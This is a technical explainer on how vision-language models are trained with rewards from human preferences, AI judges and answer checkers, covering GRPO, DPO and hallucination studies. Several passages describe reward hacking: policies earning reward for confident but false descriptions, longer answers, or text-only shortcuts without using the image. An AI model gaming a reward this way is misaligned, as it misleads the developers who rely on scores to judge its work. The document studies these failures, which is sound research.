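# Reward Signals for Training Vision-Language Models: Human Preferences, AI Judges and Verifiable Rewards

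## How a reward trains a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to read charts and scanned documents, describe photographs and answer questions about diagrams. Developers first pretrain the model on very large collections of images and text, which gives it general knowledge. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In the last stage, the model writes its own answers. Each answer gets a reward, a number that represents how good it is, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from human preferences, an AI judge, or a program that compares the answer with a known one.

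### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a long list of numbers. To let it take in images, developers add a vision encoder, which turns small patches of an image into lists of numbers, and a connecting network (a "merger" or "projector"), which converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 patches, or 4,096 in total. It then averages over neighbouring patches to shrink the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives the image as 256 visual tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen3-VL instead merges each two-by-two block of features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

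After that step the visual tokens have no special status. In Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes it, they join the word embeddings in the language model's context. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution computed from the image, the question and the answer so far. Nothing in this design forces the next token to depend on the image. The model can also predict it from the question and the answer so far, and the language model has already had far more training in predicting from text.

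### Why imitation leaves hallucinations

A hallucination is a statement about the image that the image does not support. Supervised training leaves many hallucinations uncorrected because it raises the probability of every token in the example answer, even tokens the model could not have inferred from the image.

Some training examples are wrong. LLaVA, an early open VLM, was trained on 150,000 dialogues that GPT-4 wrote from captions and object boxes, without access to the images. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that some of these dialogues do not match their images and that automatic filters cannot easily remove them.

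Training on accurate descriptions can also make a model less accurate. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, write detailed image descriptions and trained the weaker LLaVA-1.5-7B on between 2,500 and 10,000 of them. On POPE, a test of yes/no questions about whether an object is present, every trained version scored below the original model's 85.87, and scores fell as the amount of training data increased. They attribute this to the teacher describing small things the student cannot make out, such as a computer mouse beside a laptop or a lamp in the background. The student can lower its training loss on these details only by learning which objects tend to appear in such descriptions, so it then describes a mirror or a poster that is not in the room. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so the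 size of the effect may not carry over to current models, but the mechanism requires only that the teacher can see details the student cannot.

The student falls back on its language prior, which is what it would predict from text patterns alone, without the image. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) shows the resulting pattern of errors. The models it covers reliably recognise objects that are present and reject random absent ones, but they report absent objects that would be plausible in the scene, especially when the question presupposes them. Chen and colleagues found a related inconsistency within one model, LLaVA-1.5, which described a clock on a wall that had none, then correctly answered "No" when asked whether there was a clock. When they deleted from 500 captions every hallucinated object for which the model answered "No" when asked about it, the share of captions with a hallucination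 fell from 49 to 36 percent. They asked only about objects already known to be absent, so a model that tended to answer "No" would also have done well.

Visual grounding means that an answer depends on the relevant content of the image rather than on the prior. A rough way to measure it is to compare a model's scores with and without the image. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested six open models this way in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*. The models correctly answered 40 to 69 percent of a set of ordinary benchmark questions with the image and 5 to 9 percent without it. The image clearly matters to the score on those questions, but the test doesn't show whether a model used the right part of it. A question set with more guessable answers would also give a smaller gap.

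### One chart, three rewards

Suppose a vision-language model is shown a bar chart of a bookshop's sales and asked how many more copies the shop sold in 2024 than in 2023. The bars show 40,000 copies for 2023 and 55,000 for 2024, and the known answer is 15,000. In one answer, the model cites both bars correctly and gives 15,000. In another, it misreads the second bar as 60,000 and gives 20,000.

A person can look at the chart and say which answer is better. This produces a preference pair, which is two answers to the same image and question with one marked as better. Sun and colleagues told their crowdworkers to judge honesty first, by preferring the response with fewer hallucinations, and to compare helpfulness only when both responses had none. They paid about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons. People can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers use the pairs to train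 a reward model, which learns to give the preferred answer a higher score and is then used in place of the raters. Sun and colleagues' reward model had the same architecture as the VLM, with the last output converted to a single number.

An AI judge replaces the rater with a model that assesses the answer in writing. *Chart-RL* (Bai, Dhanda and Jain, 2026) uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the judge and gives it the known answer along with the response from the model being trained. The judge awards 1 if the answer is right and the reasoning leads to it, 0.5 if the answer is right but the reasoning does not support it, and 0 if the answer is wrong. A response that reads the bars as 60,000 and 40,000 but still gives the correct answer of 15,000 would get 0.5. The judge also accepts "5200" for "5,200", which an exact string comparison would reject.

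An answer checker is the option that needs the fewest resources. In *Chart-RL* (unrelated to the other paper with that short title), Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extract the number from the response and compute its relative error against the known value. The reward is 1 if the error is within a set tolerance and 0 otherwise. In the bookshop example, an answer of 20,000 is off by a third, so its reward is 0. This is a verifiable reward, meaning that a fixed check computes it against a known answer or property. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

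Their experiment also compared the reward with imitation, using the same 3-billion-parameter model and 448 difficult charts. The model's accuracy on the MultiChartQA benchmark was 35.2 percent before training. Plain supervised training lowered it to 32.9 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant, while training with the reward raised it to 41.1 percent. Training the model to imitate worked-out reasoning from GPT-4o raised it to 39.1 percent, and on a second benchmark this version came within 0.3 points of the reward-trained model. Much of the reward's advantage over plain supervised training may therefore come from practising the reasoning, whether the model learns it through a reward or by imitation.

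### What training does with the score

The model in training is called the policy, because the mathematics treats it as a rule for choosing answers. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text-only mathematics, has become a standard way to turn rewards into changes in a policy. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G answers. Each gets a reward r, and the algorithm computes an "advantage", which measures how far the answer stands above or below its group:

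$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the bookshop question and the checker accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. It reinforces a correct answer more strongly when correct answers are rarer. A single correct answer among eight would have an advantage of +2.65, while seven correct answers would have +0.38 each. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation. With two correct answers, dividing by seven instead of eight when calculating it gives advantages of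 +1.62 and −0.54.

Every token in an answer receives the whole answer's advantage. The update divides the token's probability under the current policy by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Clipping removes any further gain from moving the ratio beyond a small band around 1, so a chance result in one group cannot change the model much. Older methods trained a second network, often as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO avoids training this network by using the group's average reward instead.

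If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the group contributes nothing to the policy update, because every reward equals the mean and every numerator in the formula is zero. For a policy that gets a question right with probability p, the chance of such a group is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight answers, that is about 10 percent at p = 0.25 and 66 percent at p = 0.95 or p = 0.05. *SCOPD* (2026) describes a VLM run that stalled this way. With groups of four, the starting model already answered all four correctly on over half of the prompts, and only about a third of groups had mixed results. Accuracy did not improve in 2,500 steps, though the model got better at following the required output format.

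Developers therefore select questions of moderate difficulty. *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling during training until the batch contains only prompts that the model answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. The Qwen3-VL team discarded image questions on which all 16 trial answers were wrong, and questions on which the model in training was right more than 90 percent of the time. StepFun, another Chinese developer, made 24 attempts at each prompt and kept the prompts with both successes and failures, according to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026). A correctness reward of this kind can strengthen only what the policy already does successfully some of the time.

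Training a model to maximize a reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward without doing the intended task better. Sun and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for cases where high scores from the reward model do not bring better human judgments. In their first experiments, they built the reward model from the same supervised model as the policy, and it sometimes failed to detect the policy's hallucinations. The policy can then be rewarded for descriptions that are confident and detailed but false.

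The usual precaution is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the form that Sun and colleagues give, training maximises

$$r(I,x,y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid I,x)\big)$$

averaged over images I, prompts x and the policy's answers y. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average logarithm of how much likelier the policy's answers have become than they were under the starting model. With β at 0.05, say, an answer that has become a hundred times as likely contributes a cost of about 0.23, which a reward of 1 easily outweighs and a gain of 0.1 does not. GRPO in its original form puts the penalty in the training loss and leaves the reward alone, so a group with equal rewards still feels this pull back towards the start. The penalty limits how far the policy moves and has no bearing on whether the direction is a good one.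 If β is small enough for the model to learn much, it is also small enough for the model to learn something unwanted.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻ it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right)$$

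where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and π_ref is the starting model. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. Because the formula measures both changes against the starting model, it has a drift penalty built in. DPO is simpler to run than GRPO, but in its basic form the pairs are fixed in advance. As training proceeds they describe answers that the policy has stopped writing. *DeepSeekMath* found evidence that this matters in a neighbouring method, which trains a model on its own correct answers: fresh samples from the current policy did about as well as old ones at first and clearly better later on. Chen and colleagues get round the problem by generating new pairs from the updated model before each round of DPO.

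A reward can also be useful without training. In Best-of-N, the model writes N answers and a scorer picks the one to keep. If the policy answers the bookshop question correctly a quarter of the time, eight attempts will include at least one correct answer about 90 percent of the time, and a perfect scorer would pick it. A flawed scorer favors answers that it overrates, and a larger N makes such answers more likely to appear.

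### Evidence in the image, reward on the text

All of these methods came to VLMs from text-only models, and the transfer introduced a difficulty that is easy to see in the RLVR objective for VLMs in *HopChain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The policy produces an output o from an image I and a question q. The reward, R(o, a), is computed without the image. It is 1 if o is equivalent to the known answer a and 0 if it is not.

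In the bookshop example, suppose a response misreads both bars, as 65,000 and 50,000, but subtracts correctly and gives 15,000. The checker awards 1 because the number matches. The judge used by Bai and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b, would very likely award 1 as well, because it takes only text, and the written reasoning does lead to the right answer. In a group of eight with two successes, this response gets the same advantage, +1.73, as one that read the chart correctly. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, as *ASTERISM* (2026) points out for questions about several images, so the update reinforces the false readings along with the correct answer.

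The reward carries information about the image because someone worked out the known answer by looking at the chart. A policy that ignores the image should therefore lose in the long run, to the extent that the question alone does not give the answer away. If the bookshop question had offered four options, a policy choosing at random would have got two right out of eight on average, as in the case worked above. The effect of such luck cancels out over many questions because the correct option changes from one to the next. But if sales charts in the training set mostly rise, or the correct option is often the longest, the effect does not cancel out, and the reward reinforces this text-only shortcut as readily as it reinforces reading the bars. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) reports that training without any images still recovers a large part of the benchmark gain.

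Human preferences only partly avoid the problem. The rater saw the chart, but during training the policy gets its score from a reward model. That model receives the image as more tokens in its context and, like any other VLM, can predict from the text while ignoring the image.

The missing check is on perception, where VLMs make most of their mistakes. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to classify the errors of one reasoning VLM. It attributed 55 percent to perception, such as misread charts, and 33 percent to logic. Wang and colleagues, using human annotators on a much larger model, also found that perception errors were the largest group. Training may also leave the image encoder unchanged. StepFun kept the vision encoder of STEP3-VL-10B frozen throughout reinforcement learning, so the reward could change how the language model used its visual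 tokens but not what they contained.

Choosing questions that the language prior gets wrong is one way to make a text-only check depend on the picture. The Qwen3-VL team did this in the last stage of training, using counting tasks with unexpected answers and clock faces that are hard to read. A policy that answers these questions from habit, without using the picture, gets a reward of zero.

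## Preference labels from people and from AI models

Human annotators and AI labellers that accept images can both look at the image when they compare two answers, so their preference labels can penalise a misread bar in a chart that an answer checker would miss. But a label records only which of two answers is better, and training with a reward model needs a score for every answer, including the many that nobody has compared.

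### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to get scores from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives 1.2 to the bookshop answer that reads both bars correctly and 0.4 to the answer that misreads one. The gap is 0.8, which implies a 69 percent chance that a rater prefers the first answer. To train the reward model, developers minimise

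$$-\log \sigma\big(r(I,x,y^+) - r(I,x,y^-)\big)$$

averaged over all the pairs, where y⁺ is the answer the rater preferred. If the rater chose the correct reading, the loss on this pair is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the rater chose the misreading, it is −log 0.31, or 1.17. The push on the scores is also stronger in that case, because the slope of the loss equals the probability that the model had given to the answer the rater turned down (0.69 instead of 0.31).

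Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69 percent, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another score for the same image and question. The loss also doesn't account for the rater's reasons. If preferred answers in the data tend to be longer, the reward model can lower its loss by giving longer answers higher scores.

DPO uses the same formula. When a policy maximises a reward with a penalty for drifting from the reference model, the reward equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the image and question. That term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels. This leaves the Bradley–Terry loss, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of a reward model's score.

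### Early human labels: comparing and correcting

Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons from crowdworkers to train LLaVA-RLHF, which they describe as the first large multimodal model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The supervised model generated both answers in each pair, and the crowdworkers judged them on honesty first and then helpfulness. A single reward model had to learn both criteria from the resulting labels.

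Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of two sizes, which raised its scores for general quality but not its score on a hallucination benchmark. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates the general quality of answers, the supervised model scored 86.3. Training against the smaller reward model raised this to 87.8, and training against a 13-billion-parameter one raised it to 93.4. On MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions designed to provoke hallucinations, all three versions scored 1.8 out of 6. Sun and colleagues found that the policy had learned to write longer answers, which the reward model scored higher but which left more room for error.

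To fix this, they gave the reward model written facts about each photograph, both when it learned from the comparisons and when it scored the policy. These were five human-written captions, or three written explanations of the answer if the question came from a dataset that had them. They also subtracted a penalty when the policy contradicted a known yes/no or multiple-choice answer, and another that grew with the number of tokens. Together, these changes raised the MMHal-Bench score to 2.1 and the LLaVA-Bench score to 94.1. The published comparison does not separate the effect of the captions from that of the penalties, so the length penalty alone may account for much of the gain. Captions also cover only what their writers thought worth mentioning, so the reward model still has to read a clock in the image if no caption gives the time.

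In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people mark the errors in answers to 146 prompts and found that 72.6 percent of LLaVA-RLHF's answers still contained hallucinations, compared with 80.8 percent for the original LLaVA. They blamed the preference labels for the remaining hallucinations. Long answers usually have different strengths and flaws, so annotators struggle to say which is better overall. Even when the choice is clear, the label doesn't identify which words made one answer better, and the two answers also differ in phrasing unrelated to accuracy.

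RLHF-V collected preference labels by having annotators correct answers instead of ranking them. They rewrote only the wrong segments of 1,400 answers from Muffin, a 13-billion-parameter VLM. Each corrected answer was then labeled as preferred and the original as rejected. Answers averaged 64 words and between two and three corrected segments. Objects accounted for 41 percent of the corrections, positions for 20 percent and numbers for 17 percent.

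In ordinary DPO, the few corrected words would have no more weight than the many unchanged ones. Yu and colleagues therefore replaced the log-probability of an answer with a weighted average:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i \in \text{unchanged}} \log p_i + \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{corrected}} \log p_i\Big], \qquad N = n_{\text{unchanged}} + \gamma\, n_{\text{corrected}}$$

Here p_i is the probability of token i given everything before it, and γ was 5. In a 64-token answer with 6 tokens in corrected segments, those 6 are 9 percent of the tokens but get 34 percent of the weight.

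The share of Muffin's answers with any hallucination fell from 74.7 to 55.5 percent on the human-checked prompts. The share with an invented or wrong object fell from 33.6 to 21.9 percent, the relative drop of about 35 percent reported in the abstract. Half of the drop in answers with any hallucination came from fine-tuning Muffin on VQAv2, an existing set of human-written short answers about images, which had already lowered the share to 65.1 percent. The weighting contributed little, since plain DPO on the same corrections reached 57.5 percent, a difference of about three answers in 146.

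The case for corrections is stronger on data efficiency. With 200 corrected answers, the model reached about the same hallucination rate as a version trained on 2,200 of LLaVA-RLHF's comparisons. The training also reduced errors from the language prior. LLaVA-1.5 was on average 9.2 percentage points more likely to hallucinate common household or street objects in scenes where they usually appear. The increase was 1.7 points for RLHF-V and 5.0 for GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time.

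### A larger human dataset, with reasons

Later developers collected similarly detailed human feedback on more tasks and stronger models. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) selected about 30,000 questions covering images, video and safety from a pool of 10 million. They collected answers from strong models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Over two months, more than 50 annotators scored each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, ranked the answers and wrote down their reasons. Their rankings produced more than 120,000 comparison pairs. Questions that called for long answers took more than eight minutes each to annotate, on average.

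Ties normally waste an annotator's time because they produce no preference pair. To get a pair from a tie, the annotators wrote a correct answer when all the answers to a question were equally poor, and put deliberate errors into one of the answers when all were equally good.

An ordinary reward model learns only from which answer won, so it does not use the annotators' written reasons. The MM-RLHF reward model has one part that writes a critique of an answer and another that gives a score based on the question, answer and critique. The critique writer is trained to imitate reference critiques, and the scorer is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The annotators' notes were too brief to be good training text, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o expand them under instructions to add no new claims. During training, the scorer reads the reference critiques so that the critique writer's early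 mistakes do not disrupt its learning. After training, it reads the critiques that the model generates.

On 170 held-out pairs, a reward model without critiques picked the human-preferred answer 75 percent of the time. Training the model to write critiques raised accuracy to 79 percent when it learned from the original notes and 85 percent when it learned from the expanded notes. Supplying the human critique at test time raised accuracy to 93 percent. This suggests that most of the remaining errors come from judging the answer against the image rather than from turning that judgment into a score. But some of the gain is expected, because a human critique often reveals which answer the human preferred.

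GPT-4o scored lower, at 74 percent, on the same pairs, which came from the same collection as the reward model's training data. But on a separate benchmark with general, hallucination and reasoning questions, GPT-4o averaged 62.4 and the MM-RLHF reward model 50.2. On the hallucination questions, GPT-4o scored 67.6 and the reward model 50.5. The reward model still outperformed open models ten times its size on this benchmark.

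Zhang and colleagues then trained policies on the pairs with a version of DPO that uses the reward model to set the strength of each update. If the reward model puts the preferred answer ahead by a margin δ, the usual β becomes

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\big(1 + w(1 - e^{-k\delta})\big)$$

where w and k are constants, so that clear-cut pairs count for more, up to a limit of 1 + w times the base value. The effects on LLaVA-OneVision-7B were uneven. Its win rate on WildVision, a test of conversation about images, rose from 15 to 37 percent, and its average rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 40 to 14 percent. Scores on POPE, the test of whether objects are present, rose by about one point or less. The hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench stayed at 38.5 percent, and accuracy on one benchmark of high-resolution images fell by about a point. Some 120,000 careful human comparisons changed how the model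 talks, and what it refuses, much more than what it sees. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout.

### GPT-4V as the annotator

In 2023, while RLHF-V's annotators were correcting answers by hand, another group used GPT-4V to label preferences. *Silkie* (2023) introduced the dataset, and *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes the fuller version, which has 82,400 instructions. For each instruction, at least four models from a pool of twelve wrote answers. GPT-4V received the image, the instruction and the answers, rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethics, and explained its ratings. These ratings produced 399,400 preference pairs.

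The answer with the higher average rating was preferred. This differs from the rule that Sun and colleagues gave their crowdworkers. Under averaging, an answer rated 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics beats one rated 3, 4 and 5, even though the first is less faithful to the image.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on these pairs with DPO and called the result Silkie. Its perception score on MME, a broad benchmark, rose from 1,439 to 1,540, and its MMHal-Bench score rose from 2.89 to 3.02. When they replaced the ratings with a crude rule that always preferred GPT-4V's own answer, the perception score fell to 1,210. Always preferring the longest answer lowered it to 1,334. The ratings therefore taught the model more than to imitate GPT-4V's style or write longer answers.

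They then compared 1,400 GPT-4V-labelled pairs with the 1,400 human corrections from RLHF-V. The human corrections reduced hallucination but lowered scores on other abilities, while the AI labels improved perception and general ability but barely changed the hallucination score. The two sets also covered different prompts, so the comparison tests breadth of topic as much as the source of the labels.

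Later projects have used AI help mainly to train specialised critics. *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025) gives LLaVA-Critic and VisualPRM400K as examples, and notes that human experts still build the benchmarks that test such critics. Its own test for reward models pairs wrong AI answers with versions corrected by human annotators, much as RLHF-V's training data did.

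### Splitting answers into claims

VLFeedback depended on a proprietary model that was much stronger than the one in training. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, a team that includes several of the RLHF-V researchers, asked whether an open model could do the labelling. Their method makes the labeller's task easier:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same image and prompt. The settings stay the same and only the random seed changes, so the answers resemble each other in style and differ mainly in content.
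2. A small language model splits each answer into separate factual claims and leaves out opinions.
3. It turns each claim into a yes/no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. The labeller, an open VLM, looks at the image and answers each question. It rejects a claim if it gives "no" a higher probability than "yes".
5. An answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims. Two answers with different scores form a pair, with at most two pairs for each prompt.

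An answer checker accepts the bookshop response because it reached 15,000, even though it misread both bars. Here the labeller would answer a separate question about each bar and, if it can read the chart, would reject both readings. The response would then score −2, while one that read the chart correctly would score 0.

Scoring answers by the number of rejected claims favours answers that make fewer claims, so Yu and colleagues dropped pairs in which the preferred answer was too short, until the average difference in length was below one word. They also tried scoring by the share of claims rejected, but people agreed with 83.3 percent of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7 percent when scoring by number.

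After building the pairs, they trained the policy with DPO, had the updated policy write new answers, and repeated the process for four rounds.

Yu and colleagues tested the splitting step by training LLaVA-1.5-7B on labels from different sources. Before this training, 54.5 percent of the model's detailed image descriptions contained a hallucinated object.

| Source of the labels | Pairs that people agreed with | Descriptions with a hallucinated object after training |
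|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, with claim splitting | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, one overall rating for each answer | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| OmniLMM 12B, with claim splitting | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V ratings from VLFeedback | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Training on labels made without splitting brought almost no improvement because the labels were so poor. With splitting, even the 12-billion-parameter labeller produced better training data for this purpose than GPT-4V's overall ratings. However, VLFeedback's ratings also covered helpfulness and ethics, which a test of hallucinated objects doesn't measure.

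A separate experiment tested the first step, using the prompts from RLHF-V. When the policy generated both answers in each pair under the same conditions, 10.1 percent of the trained model's descriptions contained a hallucinated object. The figure was 25.7 percent when the researchers used RLHF-V's human-corrected text as the preferred answer, even though that text was more accurate. Yu and colleagues suggest that the human text introduced superficial differences between preferred and rejected answers, and that the model learned these instead. The experiment tested human corrections of other models' answers, so it is weaker evidence about pairs in which both answers come from models under different settings.

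### When a model labels its own answers

Yu and colleagues also used OmniLMM 12B as both the policy and the labeller. The share of its descriptions with a hallucinated object fell from 19.4 to 4.5 percent. That test covers only common objects, but the share of answers with any hallucination also fell on the 146 human-checked prompts, from 52.7 to 35.6 percent, compared with 45.9 percent for GPT-4V. Because people checked these answers, the gain cannot result from the model labelling its own mistakes as correct.

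A model can correct itself in this way because checking a claim is easier than writing a long description. In a description, each sentence builds on the last, and the language prior adds objects that usually appear together. A yes/no question about one object removes most of that context. This is also why LLaVA-1.5 could correctly say there was no clock in an image just after describing one. Self-labelling cannot fix an error that the model makes both when describing and when checking. For example, if the model cannot read a clock, it will label its own wrong time as correct, and training will not discourage the error.

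Zhang and colleagues got less encouraging results with a 7-billion-parameter model. They had it write up to eight answers to each prompt, ranked these with various reward models and trained it on the resulting pairs. The model improved far less than it did when trained on human-labelled answers from stronger models. On hard multiple-choice questions, all eight of its answers were sometimes wrong, which left no correct answer to prefer. The two findings are compatible, because a model that writes several descriptions of a kitchen will usually produce at least one that doesn't mention a nonexistent toaster, whereas a model that can't solve a geometry problem may never produce the right answer. Zhang and colleagues also relied on whole-answer scores, which the RLAIF-V experiments had shown to be the weak point.

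### Cost, disagreement and inherited error

AI labels cost far less than human ones. Li and colleagues spent about $0.004 per instruction, or some $330 for the whole dataset, to have GPT-4V rate four answers on three criteria. They put the price of human labels at $0.50 per LLaVA-RLHF sample, though Sun and colleagues' total of about $3,000 works out to $0.30 per comparison. RLAIF-V's labelling incurred no fees but took computing time. For the 7B model, collecting the data took 48 hours on eight A100 processors and training took 6. The data collection used roughly a minute and a half of one processor's time for each of the 16,000 instructions.

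It is hard to say whether AI labels are as good as human ones, because the studies measure agreement differently. Li and colleagues found that in a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 76 percent of the time, as often as the annotators agreed with each other, and concluded that it was a reliable substitute. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched their human labels on 74 percent of pairs and concluded that human annotation was still necessary. The figures are similar, but the first study used agreement between annotators as its standard, while the second used labels that experts had reviewed. RLAIF-V's 96.7 percent is not directly comparable with either figure, because it counts a pair as correct if people judged the preferred answer to be at least as good as the rejected one. VLFeedback's labels reached 92.3 percent on that measure.

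Two sets of labels can also have the same agreement rate but different kinds of error. Suppose 90 percent of careful raters would prefer answer A, but one label in ten gets flipped at random. Then A wins 82 percent of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The best-fitting Bradley–Terry gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5, but A still comes out ahead, and more data makes the estimate more precise. If a labeller instead consistently misreads a certain kind of chart, the wrong answer comes out ahead, and collecting more of its labels won't correct the error. People make systematic errors too, but when a single model labels 82,400 instructions, each of its systematic errors affects every relevant pair. Li and colleagues show cases where GPT-4V misjudged what was in the image and warn that it may favour wordy but inaccurate answers.

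Human labels also go out of date. RLHF-V's corrections covered answers from Muffin, the original LLaVA and a few other models, but not LLaVA-1.5-7B. RLAIF-V found that LLaVA-1.5 made different kinds of mistakes, and that after training on those corrections it still hallucinated objects in 28.5 percent of its descriptions. Training it instead on labels from LLaVA-NeXT for LLaVA-1.5's own answers to the same prompts reduced this to 10.1 percent. An AI labeller can easily supply new labels for each new model, which would be expensive to collect from people.

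### Fitting the pairs without the image

The policy may learn the preferences without using the images, even when every label is right and the labeller looked carefully at each image. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, showed this by training Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter VLM, with ordinary DPO on 10,000 of Silkie's GPT-4V-labelled pairs, once with the images and once without. The version trained without images did about as well on MMHal-Bench, or slightly better.

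The benefit of the images was hard to detect partly because DPO did little with or without them. With images, it raised Bunny's score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6. But the experiment shows that the text of the preference pairs was enough to produce that gain.

This happens because the DPO loss compares two answers to the same image and never compares one image with another. If preferred answers tend to be more cautious, training can lower the loss by making cautious wording more likely for every image. For example, if training makes a preferred answer about 3,000 times as likely (a log-ratio of 8) and leaves the rejected one unchanged, then with β at 0.1 the scaled gap between their log-ratios is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37. The loss is the same whether that increase depends on the image or would have been just as large with a blank one.

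mDPO adds a pair in which only the image changes. The question and the preferred answer stay the same, the original image I⁺ counts as preferred, and a damaged image I⁻ counts as rejected:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid I^+,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid I^+,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid I^-,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid I^-,x)}\right)$$

The loss falls only if training raises the answer's probability by a larger factor with the intact image than with the damaged one, which is a random crop of less than 20 percent of the original. If training makes the answer 3,000 times as likely with both images, the gap is zero and the loss stays at its starting value of log 2, or 0.69. Wang and colleagues also tried using an unrelated image in place of the crop, but it worked less well because it was too easy to tell apart from the original.

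mDPO adds another term to address a weakness that DPO also has in text-only models. DPO's loss depends on the difference between the log-ratios of the two answers, so the preferred answer can become less likely as long as the rejected one's log-ratio drops by more. For example, log-ratios of −10 for the preferred answer and −18 for the rejected one give the same loss of 0.37 as +8 and 0, although the preferred answer is now about 22,000 times less likely than at the start. The added term, −log σ(β log(π/π_ref)), penalizes a low log-ratio for the preferred answer alone. It is 1.31 when that log-ratio is −10 and 0.37 when it is +8.

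With both additions, Bunny's MMHal-Bench score rose to 2.96, and the share of its descriptions with a hallucinated object fell to 27.0 percent, from 44.3 percent under ordinary DPO. That share was 40.3 percent without the image term and 34.3 percent without the penalty, so the image term contributed more to the reduction. Bunny improved most on questions with a false premise, such as a question about an object that isn't there. Its score on these was 1.50 after ordinary DPO and 4.17 after mDPO, though the benchmark has only about a dozen such questions. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the overall score improved less, from 2.14 to 2.39.

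Part of the reduction in hallucinations came from the models mentioning fewer objects. The AMBER benchmark also measures coverage, the share of the objects in an image that a description mentions. Bunny's coverage fell from 74.1 percent under ordinary DPO to 67.4 percent under mDPO, while the share of its descriptions with a hallucination fell from 58.9 to 37.7 percent. LLaVA-1.5's coverage fell less, from 55.1 to 52.4 percent.

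The image term also does not test whether the preferred answer is true, so it makes even a false answer depend more on the image. If GPT-4V preferred a description that mentions a lamp that isn't in the image, mDPO trains the policy to mention the lamp when given the full image.

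## AI judges and rubrics that score answers during training

A model that scores answers during training can output only a number or write an assessment that ends in a verdict, and it can judge answers one at a time or several together. These choices affect how much training costs and how easily a developer can tell why an answer scored well.

### A number or a written verdict

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) distinguishes scalar reward models, which output one number, from AI judges, which write out a score or a ranking. Any VLM can serve as a judge with a suitable prompt, but a scalar model must first be trained on preference pairs.

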